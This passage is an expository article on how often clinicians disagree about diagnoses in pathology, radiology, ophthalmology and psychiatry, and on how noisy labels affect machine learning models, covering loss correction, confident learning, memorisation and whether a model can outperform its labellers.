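The Breast Pathology Study, whose main results were published in 2015, tested 115 American pathologists on slides from 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 slides, one per patient, and chose among four diagnoses, from most to least serious: invasive cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells are still confined to the milk ducts; atypia, an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it; and benign tissue without atypia. Three specialists had already read all 240 slides separately and settled their differences in meetings. Of the 115 pathologists' 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the specialists' agreed diagnosis.

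At least nine months later, 49 of the pathologists read the same slides again. The researchers could then compare how often a pathologist agreed with the panel, with her own earlier reading and with other pathologists.

| Diagnosis | Match with the panel | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
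| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

For slides that the panel called atypia, the pathologists chose a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. A woman may miss out on closer surveillance if a pathologist overlooks her atypia, or have unnecessary surgery or radiation if the pathologist calls it DCIS.

The 75.3% measures agreement with the panel, whose verdicts were judgements too, so it should not be read as an accuracy figure. Before their meetings, the three specialists had all agreed on only 180 of the 240 slides, and on atypia their separate readings matched their final verdict 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledged having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. On 17 slides where the panel had been divided, its final verdict differed from the participants' most common diagnosis.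 When the researchers used the participants' diagnosis as the reference for those slides instead, the overall result changed little.

The test was harder than ordinary work. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on an American government website about patient safety, warns that the relatively difficult specimens may have inflated the error rate. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides, compared with only about 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The participants also had only one slide per patient and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague.

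The same group later estimated how often pathologists' readings would match the panel's among ordinary patients. The vast majority probably would, according to 2 Minute Medicine, an outlet that summarises medical research. But the ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, reported from the same analysis that the panel would downgrade one in five diagnoses of DCIS and half the diagnoses of atypia. Overall agreement can still be high because most biopsies are benign and pathologists usually recognise them as such. A dataset of ordinary biopsies could therefore have mostly dependable labels but poor ones for atypia.

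Results from other breast studies are similar. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a hospital review of 4,950 needle biopsies before surgery, in which the reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 403 cases, or about 8%. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a 2023 evidence review, covers 12 studies of how pathologists grade DCIS. The kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, and most were below 0.60. Pathologists agree well on whether a cancer is present, as the 0.942 in *Towards a New Standard* also suggests, but less well on how abnormal the early stages are.

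### Dividing cells

Pathologists grade many types of tumour partly by counting the dividing cells, called mitotic figures, in a fixed area of tissue. The count is scored against set thresholds, so a few disputed cells can change a patient's grade. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023) covers 503 tumours of seven types from people and dogs. One pathologist searched the images twice, marking dividing cells and cells that resembled them, and a computer model then searched for any he had missed. A second pathologist judged each candidate from a small cropped image without knowing the first pathologist's answer.

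The two experts disagreed on about 20% of the candidates. If each cell either was dividing or was not, their average error rate must have been at least 10%. These rates apply to a collection with many non-dividing cells that look like dividing ones, and most cells in a tumour would be easy for both experts to classify. A third expert decided the disputed cases and labelled about half of them as mitotic figures.

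### Chest X-rays

How well radiologists agree on a chest X-ray depends heavily on what they are looking for. *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Abdalla and Fine, 2023) analysed labels from eight radiologists for 500 images in CheXpert, a large public collection. The labels covered 14 categories, mostly findings such as pneumonia. According to the dataset's description (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)*), the radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and on pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Agreement was low for consolidation and pneumonia.

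The radiologists had only the images, with no medical history or earlier films, and Abdalla and Fine had no record of how sure each radiologist had been. A doctor on the ward who knows that a patient has a fever might diagnose pneumonia more consistently. But developers often collect labels under these conditions. The official answer for each image was the majority vote of five radiologists chosen at random from the eight, so where opinion was divided, a different five could have produced a different answer.

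Kulkarni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 across findings on chest X-rays. Radiologists agree much more when the question is simpler. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020), they had to decide only whether each of 1,344 chest X-rays was abnormal. They agreed on about 95% of them, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two radiologists may both see that something is wrong with a lung but disagree about whether it is pneumonia.

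*Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* describes a test of this idea in which six radiologists with one to sixteen years of experience labelled 100 chest X-rays twice. They were most consistent with labels that were broad or that described what was visible. The less experienced radiologists had trouble with specific labels that required interpretation. This helps explain the poor agreement on pneumonia in CheXpert, but not on consolidation, which is a descriptive label.

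The six radiologists did not always agree with themselves either. The study used a version of kappa that assumes 50% agreement by chance on any yes-or-no label, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. It ranged from 0.26 to 1 for the same radiologist on two occasions. The lowest value means that a radiologist gave the same answer about 63% of the time. The two independent readers in the running example would score 0.61 on this version, almost double their ordinary kappa of 0.31, so it matters which version a study reports.

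### Damage to the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Ophthalmologists grade it on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the stage in which fragile new vessels grow. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues gave photographs of 670 eyes to three Polish retina specialists. All three had long experience with retinal disease, but none had trained as a grader for screening.

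The three specialists gave the same grade to 58% of the eyes and three different grades to 28 eyes. Each specialist's average kappa with the other two was between 0.31 and 0.40. Nearly all the unanimous grades were for healthy eyes. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, only 2 had received that grade from all three specialists.

Screening is mainly meant to identify patients who should be referred for treatment, which here meant anyone with more than mild retinopathy. The specialists agreed on whether to refer 309 of the 335 patients (92%), but most of those patients plainly did not need referral. They disagreed about the other 26, a large number compared with the 36 patients whose final grade called for referral.

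Grzybowski and colleagues looked at four patients for whom the three specialists and a commercial screening program had each given a different grade. Two had scars from earlier laser treatment, and the difficulty was mainly in deciding how the scale applied to such patients, which a clearer rule could settle. The other two had several lesions visible in their photographs, but one of the graders recorded no retinopathy, apparently having overlooked the lesions.

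Liu and colleagues compared an optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retina specialist who had all taken the same short training course. On the 65 cases that all three considered clear enough to grade, any two of them agreed on average 99% of the time about macular oedema (a sight-threatening swelling at the centre of the retina) and 87% of the time about the severity of retinopathy, but only 61% of the time about whether the patient had some other eye disease that needed a referral.

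Liu and colleagues also included 10 cases in the set twice, and none of the three graders gave all 10 the same severity both times. The retina specialist was consistent on 9, the optometrist on 8 and the general ophthalmologist on 5. Ten cases are too few to rank the graders, and the ophthalmologist's figure was low partly because she often rejected photographs as too poor to grade.

### Psychiatric interviews

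The American Psychiatric Association tested the new criteria in the fifth edition of its manual, the DSM-5, at academic centres in the United States and Canada before publishing it in 2013. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the other's diagnosis. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises the results for 23 diagnoses. Kappas ranged from below 0.20, rated unacceptable on the trials' scale, to between 0.60 and 0.79, rated very good. The kappa was 0.28 for major depression and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

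The trials rated the result for depression "questionable". *Towards a New Standard* calls a kappa of 0.355 "fair", though it would also be "questionable" on the DSM-5 scale. These verbal ratings are conventions, so the kappa values are a safer guide.

A low kappa for diagnosing depression has more possible causes than a low kappa for reading an X-ray. Two radiologists reading the same film have the same evidence, but a patient may tell two interviewers different things, or feel better by the second interview. The criteria also require a minimum number of symptoms, so two clinicians who disagree about one symptom can record opposite diagnoses.

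### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation among professionals who judge the same cases, and they divide it by source.

Level noise is the difference between readers' averages. In Liu and colleagues' study, the general ophthalmologist rejected 27% of the cases as ungradable, the optometrist 17% and the retina specialist 3%. The first two had stricter standards for photographs.

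Pattern noise is variation in how readers respond to particular cases. One radiologist may suspect pneumonia more readily behind the heart than at the top of the lung, while her colleague does the reverse. The independent readers in the running example each label 170 films positive, so there is no level noise between them, but they disagree on 194 films.

Occasion noise is the variation in one reader's judgements of the same case at different times, for instance because she is tired or has just seen an alarming film. Kahneman and colleagues treat it as part of pattern noise. Comparing two readers on a single day cannot separate occasion noise from their lasting habits, so repeat readings by the same reader are very useful.

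Repeat readings of breast biopsies show how much one clinician's judgements can vary. For atypia, pathologists matched their own earlier reading 53% of the time, only ten percentage points more often than two different pathologists matched each other. If each pathologist had a stable personal idea of atypia, they would rarely disagree with themselves. Much of the disagreement over atypia therefore seems to exist within each pathologist. A hospital that sent every slide to the same person would remove the differences between people but keep most of that variation.

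The case often matters more than the person judging it, though differences between individuals do matter somewhat. In the Breast Pathology Study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, against 72% for those who read fewer than five. But Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' grades of chatbot answers to level noise, meaning differences in how harshly physicians grade on average. They also cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variance in errors was at the level of the individual test item. Removing the harshest and most lenient readers from a project might therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

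For judgements on a numerical scale, Kahneman and colleagues relate noise to error with a formula:

mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + pattern noise²

where bias is the average error that all the readers share, and pattern noise includes occasion noise. Suppose radiologists measure a tumour. On average they overestimate its width by 1 mm, with level noise of 1 mm and pattern noise of 2 mm. The mean squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 mm. Researchers can estimate both kinds of noise without knowing the tumour's true width, just by comparing the measurements. They cannot estimate the bias that way, because a mistake that everyone makes leaves no trace in the differences between people.

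### Diagnoses checked against stronger evidence

To find mistakes that clinicians share, researchers need evidence the clinicians did not have, such as a biopsy to check a radiologist's reading of a scan. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, published in April 2026, covers 766 breast biopsies. The tissue result fitted the imaging in 707 (92.3%), 46 showed lesions of uncertain potential, and 13 (1.7%) were true mismatches.

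In those figures, a result "fits" if it could plausibly explain the scan, so they do not mean that the radiologists were right 98% of the time. Radiologists often recommend a biopsy for something they expect to be harmless, so a benign result can fit too, and about 64% of these biopsies were benign. The comparison also leaves out any cancers the radiologists overlooked entirely, because women whose scans raised no suspicion had no biopsy.

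Autopsies are a more thorough check. *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 53 series of autopsies from four decades. It counted a missed diagnosis as a major error if it involved the patient's main disease or the cause of death. The median rate of major errors was 23.5%, and individual series ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%. In a median of 9% of autopsies, knowing the missed diagnosis might have changed the patient's outcome.

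The patients in these studies had all died, and doctors are more likely to ask for an autopsy when a death puzzles them, so the results don't show that doctors misdiagnose a quarter of all their patients. Shojania and colleagues tried to correct for the selection of deaths for autopsy. They estimated that an American hospital of the time would find major errors in about 24% of autopsies if it autopsied 5% of its dead, roughly the national average, but in about 8% if it autopsied all of them. They also found that error rates had fallen over the decades. Even an 8% error rate among all deaths would mean that doctors often misjudged something important about very sick patients they had examined closely.

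Pathologists can check a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease after death by looking for two abnormal deposits in the brain, plaques of a protein called amyloid and tangles of another called tau. During life, doctors long had to infer the disease from memory tests, the patient's history and scans that mainly ruled out other causes. *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease* (Beach, Monsell and colleagues, 2012) compared the diagnoses of 919 people at specialist American centres with what pathologists later found in their brains.

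The doctors' sensitivity was between 71% and 87% and their specificity between 44% and 71%, depending on how strictly Beach and colleagues defined Alzheimer's in the clinic and under the microscope. Under the definitions that gave the lowest specificity, the doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's in more than half of the people whose brains did not meet the criteria. Many of those people had a different brain disease that also causes dementia. The doctors also missed cases of Alzheimer's. Where they had attributed a dementia to something else, 39% of the brains met at least the minimum criteria for the disease.

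A second specialist might well have agreed with many of these specialists' wrong diagnoses, because different dementias can look alike in the clinic. A study that measured only agreement would have missed those errors. The wide ranges also reflect a choice of threshold, as with diabetes, because the amount of plaques and tangles varies from person to person, and some old people have them without dementia.

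Doctors can now check an Alzheimer's diagnosis in living patients, because amyloid and tau leave traces in the spinal fluid. Palmqvist, Tideman and colleagues (2024), in *Blood Biomarkers to Detect Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care and Secondary Care*, asked Swedish doctors for a diagnosis after an examination, cognitive tests and a brain scan, but before they had seen any amyloid or tau results. Dementia specialists identified Alzheimer's correctly in 73% of cases and primary care doctors in 61%, judged against a reference that included spinal fluid tests. The fluid tests are an imperfect reference, because some patients with amyloid and tau in the brain have symptoms caused mostly by another condition, such as damage from small strokes.

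## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

The reader in the running example labels 110 of the 1,000 films wrongly. The effect of these mistakes on a model depends less on their number than on which films are mislabelled. Mistakes scattered at random mostly distort the model's probabilities, and a little algebra can undo the distortion. But if the reader mislabels the same kind of film every time, the model learns to make the same mistakes.

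### Three patterns of error

*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) sorts label noise by what the chance of a mistake depends on. In the simplest pattern, the chance is the same for every example. For instance, a clerk entering X-ray labels might hit the wrong key one time in twenty, whether or not the patient is sick or the image is clear.

In a second pattern, the chance of a wrong label depends on the patient's true state. The mistakes in the running example fit this pattern if every sick patient has the same 20% chance of being missed and every healthy patient has the same 10% chance of a false alarm.

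The chance of a wrong label can also depend on the film itself. A small patch behind the heart is easier to miss than a lung that is white from top to bottom. Frénay and Kabán call the three patterns "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", names adapted from the statistics of missing data.

They wrote in 2014 that nobody had established when each pattern was realistic. The evidence suggests that clinicians' labelling mistakes depend on the case, because their disagreements cluster on particular cases, such as retinas with laser scars and cells halfway between normal and abnormal. Most studies nevertheless dealt with the two simpler patterns, which are much easier to analyse.

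### The algebra of scattered mistakes

Suppose the reader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every film. A film x can then get a positive label in two ways. Either the patient has the disease and the reader finds it, or the patient does not have it and she raises a false alarm:

P(label positive | x) = sensitivity × P(disease | x) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P(disease | x))

Collecting the terms gives

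P(label positive | x) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × P(disease | x)

An ideal learner converges to the left-hand side. For the reader in the running example, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.7p, where p is now the true probability of pneumonia. For a reader who has a 20% error rate in each direction, it is 0.2 + 0.6p.

| True probability of pneumonia | Ideal output, running example | Ideal output, 20% errors both ways |
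|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 17% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 57% | 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

A developer who calls a film positive when the output passes 0.5 is therefore using a cut-off of 57% on the true probability (0.4 / 0.7). Films from patients whose real chance of pneumonia is between 50% and 57% are called negative, even though pneumonia is more likely than not. If the two error rates were equal, the cut-off would stay at 50%.

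The average output is also wrong. In the running example it matches the 17% of films labelled positive, so a hospital that used it to estimate the prevalence of pneumonia would overstate the true 10% by 70%. Equal error rates don't prevent this, and in the example they raise the average to 26%. The problem is worst at low cut-offs. If the hospital set the cut-off at 0.10 to review every patient with at least a 10% risk, it would have to review all the films, because the ideal output is never below 0.10.

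The order of the patients survives, however. As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%, a film with a higher chance of pneumonia gets a higher output. Anyone who knows the reader's error rates can recover the true probability by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7. (This is one reason why a model can sometimes be more accurate than the person who labelled its training data.)

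Recovering it requires a larger dataset, because dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the chance fluctuations in the labels. For a group of similar films where half show pneumonia, the developer needs about twice as many labels as she would if every label were correct.

### A mistake the reader always makes

Now suppose the reader finds all 80 pneumonias in the open parts of the lungs and misses all 20 behind the heart, instead of missing 20 scattered ones. Her sensitivity is still 80% and her specificity 90%, so the table of her results is the same as before.

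The formula still works if we apply it to each kind of film separately. For pneumonia behind the heart her sensitivity is zero, so the formula becomes 0.1 − 0.1p. Because of her false alarms, a healthy patient gets an output of 0.1, but a patient whose film plainly shows pneumonia behind the heart gets 0. An ideal model would rank those 20 patients below the healthy ones.

More films labelled by the same reader only make the model more confident in her mistake. After 20 such films, all labelled negative, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share she would label positive is 14%. After 2,000, it is 0.15%. The test films also carry her labels, so testing does not reveal the mistake.

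### Memorised labels

So far the learner has given similar films the same prediction, but a large network can memorise each film's label, including the wrong ones. If it has enough parameters to tell apart the ten films that shared a prediction of 0.6, it can bring the loss close to zero by predicting nearly 1 for the six with positive labels and nearly 0 for the other four.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still matched 100% of the training labels. It was right on 9.78% of new photographs, which is what guessing among ten classes achieves. When trained in the same way on the true labels, the network also matched 100% of them, and was right on about 85.75%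 of new photographs. A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that they are correct. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

A dataset in which only some labels are wrong is closer to the situation in medicine. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all the labels, and the error on new photographs rose steadily with that share. The networks evidently learned whatever signal remained and memorised the rest. Standard precautions against overfitting did not reliably prevent memorisation, although one did stop one network from fitting random labels.

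According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), a network learns something about the images themselves even when the labels are meaningless, because its parameters align with the main directions in which the images vary. This can help when the network is later trained on real labels, though in some settings it hurts. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), it is still a puzzle why networks that fit their training data perfectly do so well on new natural data.

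The timing of memorisation matters to a developer with doubtful labels, because networks often learn the common patterns early in training and fit the wrong labels later. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on images of bowel cancer tissue in nine classes after randomising labels at a rate of 50%. At its peak, the network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, because the true class was still the most common label for each kind of tissue. By the end of training, its accuracy had fallen to 52.3%. Choosing when to stop using validation images with equally noisy labels gave 93.0%, so stopping early prevented nearly all of this decline.

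It undid less when the wrong labels came from classes that resembled the true one. With such labels at the same error rate, accuracy peaked at 76.6% and ended at 56.5%. Mistakes that depend on how an image looks form a pattern, which a network can presumably learn as early as it learns the correct labels.

### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows the reader's error rates, she can build the correction into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for mistakes that depend only on the true class. Call L1 the loss that a prediction would incur if the correct label were 1, and L0 the loss if it were 0. For the reader in the running example, their rule is

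corrected loss for a positive label = (0.9 × L1 − 0.2 × L0) / 0.7

corrected loss for a negative label = (0.8 × L0 − 0.1 × L1) / 0.7

where 0.9 is her specificity, 0.8 her sensitivity, and 0.2 and 0.1 are her rates of misses and false alarms.

If the model predicts a 0.7 probability of pneumonia for a film, the ordinary loss is 0.357 for a positive label (L1) and 1.204 for a negative one (L0). The corrected loss is 0.115 for a positive label and 1.325 for a negative one. A patient with pneumonia gets a positive label eight times in ten, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.115 + 0.2 × 1.325 = 0.357, which is L1. A healthy patient gets a positive label one time in ten, so the average is 0.1 × 0.115 + 0.9 × 1.325 = 1.204, which is L0. Over many films, the model therefore trains on average as if every label were right.

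Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method that changes only the weight of each label. In the running example, mistakes on positive labels would count for 0.55 and mistakes on negative labels for 0.45. This moves the cut-off on the true probability from 57% back to 50%. They report over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted.

The error rates are hard to find out, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck of such methods in practice. We cannot work them out from the labels alone. A model trained on the labels of the reader in the running example would give outputs between 0.1 and 0.8 if some films were certain to show pneumonia and others certain not to. A model trained on a perfect reader's labels would give the same range if no film was certain and the true probabilities ran from 10% to 80%. Frénay and Kabán mention a model of this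 kind with infinitely many equally good solutions, and some researchers hold that nobody can detect label noise without making assumptions.

One way to estimate a reader's error rates is to find films whose true state is beyond doubt. If the model's average output is 0.8 for unmistakable pneumonias and 0.1 for unmistakably healthy lungs, those figures estimate the reader's sensitivity and false alarm rate. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applied a two-stage approach to large networks, first estimating the error rates and then training with the corrected loss. But the reader probably makes the fewest mistakes on unmistakable films, so rates estimated from them may make her look more accurate than she is.

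The corrected loss causes a further problem with large networks. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that it can be negative even when the original loss never is. In the running example, it is −0.52 for a positive label and a prediction of 0.9, and it falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1. A network that can memorise its labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by making its predictions extremely confident. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee assumes a bounded loss, which cross-entropy is not, and it weakens as a model gets better at fitting random labels. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested could fit random labels almost perfectly, so the guarantee is of almost no use for them.

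Above all, the correction fails if the mistakes depend on the film. For the reader who finds every pneumonia except those behind the heart, subtracting 0.1 from the ideal outputs and dividing by 0.7 gives a probability of −14% for the pneumonias she misses and 129% for the others. The developer would at least notice these impossible figures, but a milder blind spot might not produce any. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to error rates that vary with the input, but this requires knowing the reader's error rates for every kind of film.

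### Finding the suspect labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and remove them. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method behind software that developers now widely use for this. The method starts by dividing the dataset into parts, four in the paper's experiments, and predicting the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model can have memorised the labels it checks.

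The program next computes a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the model gives to that class among the examples labelled with it. If an example labelled "no pneumonia" has a probability of pneumonia above the pneumonia threshold, the program counts it as a probable case of pneumonia with a wrong label. If an example passes several thresholds, the program chooses the class with the highest probability. From these counts, the program estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class. The developer then removes the suspect examples and trains a new model, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

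In the running example, suppose that the mistakes are scattered, that every film clearly shows whether the patient has pneumonia, and that the model is ideal. Its output is then 0.8 for films with pneumonia and 0.1 for the rest. The threshold for pneumonia is the average output for the 170 films labelled positive, which is (80 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.1) / 170 = 0.43. The threshold for "no pneumonia" is 0.88. The program flags the 20 missed pneumonias because their output of 0.8 is above 0.43. It also flags the 90 false alarms because their probability of "no pneumonia" is 0.9, just above 0.88. It finds all 110 mistakes and flags no correct labels.

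Northcutt and colleagues prove that this works in general if mistakes depend only on the true class and the right label is the most likely one for each class. The model's probabilities can be inexact as long as each falls on the correct side of its threshold. In the running example, the margin is small, and an output off by 0.02 would be enough to hide the false alarms.

The method fails differently on ambiguous films. If a few films with an even chance of showing pneumonia were added, their ideal output would be 0.45. That is above the threshold of 0.43, so the program would flag every negative label among them. But 82% of those labels would be right, because the reader is more reliable about healthy patients than about sick ones.

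For the reader who always misses pneumonia behind the heart, the program flags none of the 110 mistakes. The ideal output for the 20 films with missed pneumonia is 0, so their wrong labels look like the most trustworthy negative labels in the dataset. The program also narrowly misses the 90 false alarms, because the threshold for "no pneumonia" has risen to just over 0.90.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those people recognised. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the list of classes is more at fault than the labelling. Removing suspect examples from ImageNet moderately improved their models' accuracy.

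### How well the remedies work on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods for learning from noisy labels with plain training on seven medical datasets. In three of these, the label errors came from real practice rather than being artificial. DRTiD has 3,100 retinal photographs from community screening, with community health workers' grades for training and an expert consensus as the reference. Kaggle DR+ is a larger retinal collection that ophthalmologists helped to relabel. For CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection, a program extracted the training labels from the reports, and eight radiologists labelled the test images.

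The table gives the accuracy of plain training and of some of the methods at the end of training, in per cent.

| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| SCE | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| VolMinNet | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| Co-teaching | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DivideMix | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

Only SCE and CDR beat plain training on all three datasets. SCE adds a second term to the loss, which makes the model less sensitive to labels that contradict its predictions. CDR restrains the parameters that seem to be used mainly for memorising. VolMinNet, which builds on loss correction, estimates the error rates during training. It did clearly worse than plain training on two of the three datasets. Co-teaching and DivideMix treat labels with a high loss as suspect, on much the same reasoning as confident learning,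 which was not among the ten methods. Both did worse than plain training on all three datasets.

Even the successes look smaller compared with early stopping. When Ma and colleagues used noisy validation labels to choose when to stop, plain training reached 59.4% on DRTiD, and none of the ten methods matched that under the same rule. But early stopping is not dependable, since on CheXpert it gave 34.3%, lower than training to the end.

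Rare diseases explain part of the failure. A network learns a rare class slowly, so correct labels for that class have a high loss early on and look like mistakes. On a collection of skin images with 20% artificial label errors, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training and never learned to identify either class. On DRTiD, a method called DISC did well on healthy eyes but got nearly all the other grades wrong. Cleaning a medical dataset in this way can remove the cases that the model most needs to recognise.

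Artificial errors also make the methods look better than they are. In their most realistic simulation, Ma and colleagues drew the wrong label from classes that resembled the true one, but they set each image's chance of being mislabelled at random, so the simulation does not represent a reader who always fails on the same kind of image. Ma and colleagues also proposed changes, including separate thresholds for rare and common classes, that raised DISC's accuracy on DRTiD from 45.2% to 57.2%, but they describe performance on real medical labels as still limited. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for choosing among the methods when a model outlines structures in medical images.

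### Eleven consultants, eleven models

All these remedies assume that there is a correct label to recover. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) instead trained a separate model on each clinician's labels. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record consisted of the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate.

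The consultants' grades differed, and the models trained on them used different variables. To assign an A, one consultant's model relied mostly on the dose of noradrenaline, another's on the oxygen supplied, and a third's on both. Sylolypavan and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.383 on the Glasgow data, using a version of kappa for more than two readers.

They then ran the eleven models on 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern. Half came from the hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between two models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. On the version of kappa for several raters, the models agreed less about the patients who left alive (0.174) than about those who died (0.267). A hospital that bought one of these models would in effect be adopting one consultant's habits, and a patient's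 grade could depend on which consultant had labelled the training data.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also measured how "learnable" each consultant was, or how well a model could predict that consultant's grades on records held back from training. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. A low score suggests the consultant applied no steady rule, or one too complicated to learn from 60 records. Two highly learnable consultants could still disagree. One gave the middle grade, C, to 3.3% of the records and the other to 36.7%, and the kappa between their models was only 0.27 on the Bern data.

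A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants' grades scored 0.254 in Bern when A counted as the right answer for patients who left alive and E for those who died. A model trained on the majority vote of only the most learnable consultants, those with scores above 0.7, reached 0.438 and beat nearly all the individual models. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend checking how learnable each expert is before seeking a consensus.

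The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The score is in effect the share of correct answers, so always answering A would have scored 0.5, better than either model. Any answer of B, C or D counted as wrong, which favoured models that used the extreme grades freely. When Sylolypavan and colleagues used five hours of records per patient and more lenient cut-offs between the outcomes, the learnable group's advantage became slight. They acknowledge that 60 records are few, that the grades were unbalanced, and that most of their models performed poorly.

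They also tested the idea of a "super expert" whose labels should settle every dispute. They could not look at seniority because the consultants were anonymous, so they compared each model's score in Glasgow with its score in Bern. The correlation was 0.51, which they took as evidence that such an expert need not exist. This evidence is weak because a consultant whose grades are easy to predict isn't necessarily the best judge of patients.

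The same objection applies to selecting labellers by how learnable their labels are. Someone who labelled every film "no pneumonia" would be perfectly learnable, and the reader who always misses pneumonia behind the heart would score better than an equally accurate colleague whose misses are scattered. A low score can reveal careless or erratic labelling without a reference standard, but selecting labellers by this score favours consistent mistakes, which a model reproduces most faithfully.

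## Can a model become more accurate than its labellers?

People often say that a model can be no better than its labels. Minagar (2026) takes this view in *Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision*, a plan for measuring limb apraxia. This disorder, common after strokes, disrupts learned gestures such as saluting or combing hair. A camera would film patients' gestures, three trained raters would score them, and a model would learn to predict the scores. Nobody has built the system yet. Minagar expects the raters' agreement with one another to be the realistic ceiling on its performance, because "a model can be no more reliable than its labels".

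The idea also appears outside medicine. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people marked the noun phrases in sentences, and the researchers scored their work on 100 sentences against a reference version. The scores ranged from 84 to 93 out of 100. The researchers called each person's score an upper bound for any system trained on that person's labels, and the systems scored close to the people who had trained them.

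The claim has two possible meanings, and both are false if the raters' mistakes are random. A model can then agree with the raters more than they agree with each other, and it can be right about the patients more often than the raters are.

### From 89% to 100%

Suppose each of the 1,000 X-rays in the running example clearly shows whether the patient has pneumonia, and the reader's 110 mistakes are scattered at random. An ideal model then returns 0.8 for every X-ray with pneumonia and 0.1 for the rest. If the developer counts an X-ray as positive when the output is above 0.5, the model classifies all 1,000 patients correctly, although only 89% of its labels were correct.

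A model can become more accurate than its labellers because it has many similar films to learn from. If the training data contain a single film of a particular kind of pneumonia, there is a 20% chance that its label is wrong. With five such films, the chance that most of their labels are wrong is 5.8%. With eleven it is 1.2%, and with 25 it is 0.04%.

The model needs the cut-off to be more accurate than the reader. A program that answered "pneumonia" at random, with a probability equal to the model's output, would be right for 80% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones, or 89% overall, the same as the reader.

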